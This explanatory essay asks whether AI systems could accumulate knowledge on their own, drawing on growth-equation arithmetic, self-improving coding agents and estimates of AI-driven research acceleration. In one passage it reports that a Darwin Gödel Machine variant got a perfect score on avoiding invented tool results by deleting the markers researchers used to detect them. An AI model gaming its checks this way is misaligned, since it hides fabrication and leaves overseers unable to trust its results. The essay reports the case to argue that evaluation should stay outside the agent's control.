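AI systems acquire much human knowledge from their training data, but people still decide what most of these systems work on and which results to keep. If AI systems could make these decisions themselves and keep adding to what they know, knowledge would grow by a new mechanism. To count as a further regime, this growth would also have to follow an equation with a new form, because the old equation can also produce faster growth.

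### How the growth equation could change

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation. With constant exponents, it is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. L is research effort, and c scales the growth rate. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier discoveries mostly make later ones easier, and negative if they mostly use up the easy ones.

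While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers there are, and learning more about AI doesn't directly produce more people. If AI systems did all the research, better knowledge could make them more numerous and more capable. In the simplest case, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(λ + φ)

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year. What happens next depends on the sum of the exponents:

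| Years | λ + φ = 0.8 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 30 | 134 | 312 million |

If the exponent is 1, knowledge grows exponentially, at a steady 10% a year. At 0.8, knowledge keeps growing forever, but its growth rate falls to 5% a year once knowledge has increased 32-fold. At 1.2, the rate doubles to 20% after the same increase, and the formula reaches infinity in year 50. Something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips or energy, would have to stop the growth before then. The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first ten years.

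Doubling c makes every column pass through the same values in half the time, so the 0.8 column reaches 7.6 after 12.5 years instead of 25. Its growth rate still halves by the time knowledge has grown 32-fold. A company whose tools double c therefore accumulates knowledge faster but stays in the same regime.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because it could design even better machines. The 0.8 column is a counterexample to this claim. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI systems could take over all the research and progress could still slow down as ideas became harder to find. Research done entirely by AI would arguably still be a further regime, since knowledge would grow by a new mechanism and would no longer depend on the number of human researchers.

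### Generations of agents

Experiments have already produced some of what AI systems would need to accumulate knowledge without people. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the cultural ratchet in small reinforcement-learning agents. Each new generation could watch the previous one but also had to explore for itself. In one version, the agents learned in context, which resembles passing on knowledge such as a route. In the other, each generation trained new weights, which is more like passing on a skill.

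Knowledge accumulated in both versions, as long as training balanced imitation with independent learning. This makes sense, because an agent needs imitation to avoid starting from the beginning and independent learning to improve on its teacher.

The researchers chose the tasks, such as visiting several places in the right order, and set the rewards. Each task had a best possible solution, so improvement would eventually stop. Inheritance between AI systems seems fairly easy to arrange, but it is harder to get a continuing supply of new problems and a reliable way to judge the answers without relying on people.

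### Models that learn from other models

Language models can write far more text than people can, but training them on one another's output can make them worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

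Researchers call this model collapse, and it usually begins with the loss of rare things. Suppose that a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and that each new model learns from only 1,000 words written by the previous one. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

If a word is missing from the training set, the new model never learns it and can't pass it on. Real training sets are so large that only a very rare word would disappear this way, but a lot of specialised knowledge is rare.

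Keeping some human data largely prevents the problem. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the decline was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared two ways of training successive generations in a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaced the previous data, the error after n generations was n times the original error. If each generation added its data to everything collected so far, the error was at most about

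1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. After ten generations, that is 1.55 instead of 10, and it never exceeds 1.65. But this only stops mistakes from building up. The original data still comes from people, and the models add nothing to it.

To learn something new from their own output, models need a way to separate good output from bad. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 90 correct ones and 90 wrong ones, so the next model trains on data that is 50% correct. The checker can therefore make many mistakes and still help a great deal. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the data would remain 10% correct.

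AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess determine who has won. Similarly, a proof checker determines whether a mathematical proof is valid, and an experiment can test a claim in biology. People therefore don't have to supply every answer, and an AI system with a laboratory could use experimental results to correct its mistakes. But someone still has to choose which question to ask, and many questions, such as whether a theory is worth pursuing, have no quick test.

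### Programs that improve themselves

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, depends on automatic checks of this kind. A person supplies a program and code that scores it. Language models then propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs each new version, and the best versions become starting points for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires.

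AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's code changes, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. This feedback loop is real but weak, since halving the training time would take 69 gains of that size. People chose the targets and wrote the scoring code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in the same month, comes closer to improving itself. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions, so a mediocre one can still become the ancestor of a better one. Over 80 rounds, its success rate at repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%.

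The researchers chose the test and the procedure for selecting which version to modify, and the agent couldn't change either. One of their experiments showed why this separation matters. When they asked the system to stop inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the inventions.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the software around the language model, because the model stays the same. The agent can learn to use the model better, but the model's ability should eventually limit the agent.

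Newer systems have made larger gains under the same restriction. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of work up to 21 November, describes AIDE², a system that ran for eight days without help and found seven improvements to the software around its model. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%. People compiled those tasks, and neither system changed its underlying model.

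The same survey describes an experiment in which models edited their own weights. A model with 27 billion weights improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse. Editing weights is closer to editing the learner, the mechanism most likely to change the growth equation. But the eight rounds show only that the gains can add up. For the exponent to exceed 1, the improved model must also be better at finding the next improvement, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem.

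AI systems may need a lot of resources to accumulate knowledge without people, because they have to check what they produce. In one study cited by 虎嗅网, checking took up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the resources used for self-improvement, while a simple alternative used about two thirds less text. If generating ideas comes to take few resources but testing them still takes many, a system with millions of ideas could still progress slowly.

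### Learning that lasts

When a conversation ends, most language models still lose what they worked out in it, unless someone saves it for them. Critics, including Byrnes in January 2025, often cite this lack of continual learning as a reason to doubt that current models could accumulate knowledge.

Changing a model's weights after every task wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The same weights store many different skills, so training on a new task can damage old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If each new lesson erased 2% of what a model had learned from earlier ones, its total knowledge would level off at the equivalent of 50 lessons, just as a culture's knowledge levels off if people forget a fixed share of it in each generation.

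Developers have several ways around this. A model can write notes and read them later, as Astra did when it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games. It can also save a useful program or tool, as the self-improving coding agents do. Notes are easy to write and correct, but the model has to find the right ones and understand them again each time. They also suit facts better than skills, since people don't learn a skill like riding a bicycle by reading a manual.

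Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says the claim that AI can't keep learning after training is becoming harder to defend. That seems right for complete systems with notes and tools, but it is much less clear for the models inside them. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still described algorithms that learn efficiently from little data and update a model's weights during use as something a future system might discover. The experiment with the 27-billion-weight model shows that models can make useful changes to their own weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary work can produce lasting improvements without the models losing older skills.

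A stock of knowledge can grow without any single model learning forever, so critics may also be asking too much of the individual model. Human culture accumulates even though everyone eventually dies, because people teach their successors. A company can do something similar by training its next model on the best work of the last one, although this takes months and people manage most of it. Continual learning would matter most for knowledge that is hard to write down and for fields in which a delay of months does serious harm.

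### AI systems that do AI research

AI research is an important test because it is how AI systems could make better AI systems. If those in turn made still better ones, L in the growth equation would rise with A. AI companies already use their models for much of this work. According to 虎嗅网, AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of the proposed changes had little human involvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that AI systems also propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

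Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led.

Even if the figure is accurate, it implies less of a speedup than one might expect. Suppose that human time is the only limit, that AI takes a share of the work completely off people's hands, and that people do the rest at the same speed as before. The research then becomes faster by a factor of

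1 / (1 − share)

This is 1.35 at 26%, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%, so the last few tasks that need people matter more than all the earlier ones. The calculation leaves out the help AI gives with work that people still lead, which may well be the larger effect at present.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and lasted up to six days, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

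Running out of time or money wasn't the main problem, since neither agent spent even half of its budget and one declared its project complete seven hours early. The agents had also asked automatic reviewers to criticise their drafts, and these found many of the faults that the human graders later did. But the agents mostly failed to fix these faults, continued with unpromising ideas, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. So they had at least a partial way to check their work, but used it badly.

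Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge other approaches to it harshly. Newer models may also do better. Still, the result fits the selection problem Byrnes described, in which a group has to recognise its good ideas before it can build on them.

Anthropic got a much better result on a question with a clearer measure of success. According to Business Standard, it asked Claude agents to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem after more than 800 combined hours of work. People had chosen the question, and the agents spent many more hours on it, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and AI. But the result suggests that agents can do research well when they can tell whether they are making progress.

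### Whether progress is feeding on itself

Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a figure in that version. METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

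After an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic that ended on 29 October, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had previously (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping people rather than working alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

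Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check.

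Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that the details could help competitors go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

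Whether the true factor is 1.7 or 2 matters for safety, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. But neither figure shows that the growth equation has changed, since a larger c could produce either. If the exponent were above 1, the pace would keep rising as the models improved, even with the same number of people and chips.

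The rise in recent estimates reflects a change in the data as well as any change in the pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists a factor of at least 1.5 from one of Anthropic's model reports, about 1.7 from a later one, and then METR's 1.9. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away. But Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models.

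Employees' estimates of their own productivity rose even faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

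OpenAI may have reached a similar stage. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, says that OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 as High for AI self-improvement in November. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, that rating meant a model helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A model could do this without being able to replace the researcher.

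### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether better AI raises research effort enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, A triples.

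They assume that A has tripled each year and that research effort has roughly tripled too. Under steady growth, the growth rate of A divided by that of research effort equals λ / (1 − φ). If that ratio is 1, then λ + φ = 1, which is the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. Which of these happens then depends on whether research effort rises in proportion to A.

To find out, they used Epoch AI's index of model ability. Tripling A adds about seven points to a model's score. For effort to triple as well, each point would have to raise it by about 15%. The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

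4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. Seven points would then not quite double research effort, when it needed to triple. If λ and φ are both 0.5, for example, the exponent comes to about 0.78 instead of 1. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but if people and chips stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which makes this conclusion safer. METR (2026) found in May that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Research also needs computers for experiments, so if computers are the main limit, making engineers four times as productive will increase research effort by much less than that.

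But the result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, the ratio of the growth rates would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the required gain would fall from 15% per point to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, and effort has probably grown faster since companies began to use coding agents heavily.

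The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the most recent gains may be larger. A controlled experiment could check this by comparing researchers using the newest internal model with researchers using the earlier one. At 15% per point, it takes about five points to double research effort. If the newest model scored less than five points above the earlier one, and staff really were twice as productive with it, that gain would pass the threshold. The October polls are far too unreliable to show that it did.

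An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to

0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505

so overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.98. Further improvements to the same process would achieve almost nothing until someone improved the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI might cause one first in work that is easy to test, such as making code run faster, and contribute less to designing new kinds of model. An acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at AI research and mathematics while its other abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

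Reinvested revenue could sustain an acceleration in AI progress even if better algorithms alone could not. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips can train better models or run more AI researchers. This loop would be slower, though, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, and for now they need many people to do that.

The most useful missing figure is the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting figure, outsiders can't tell whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.
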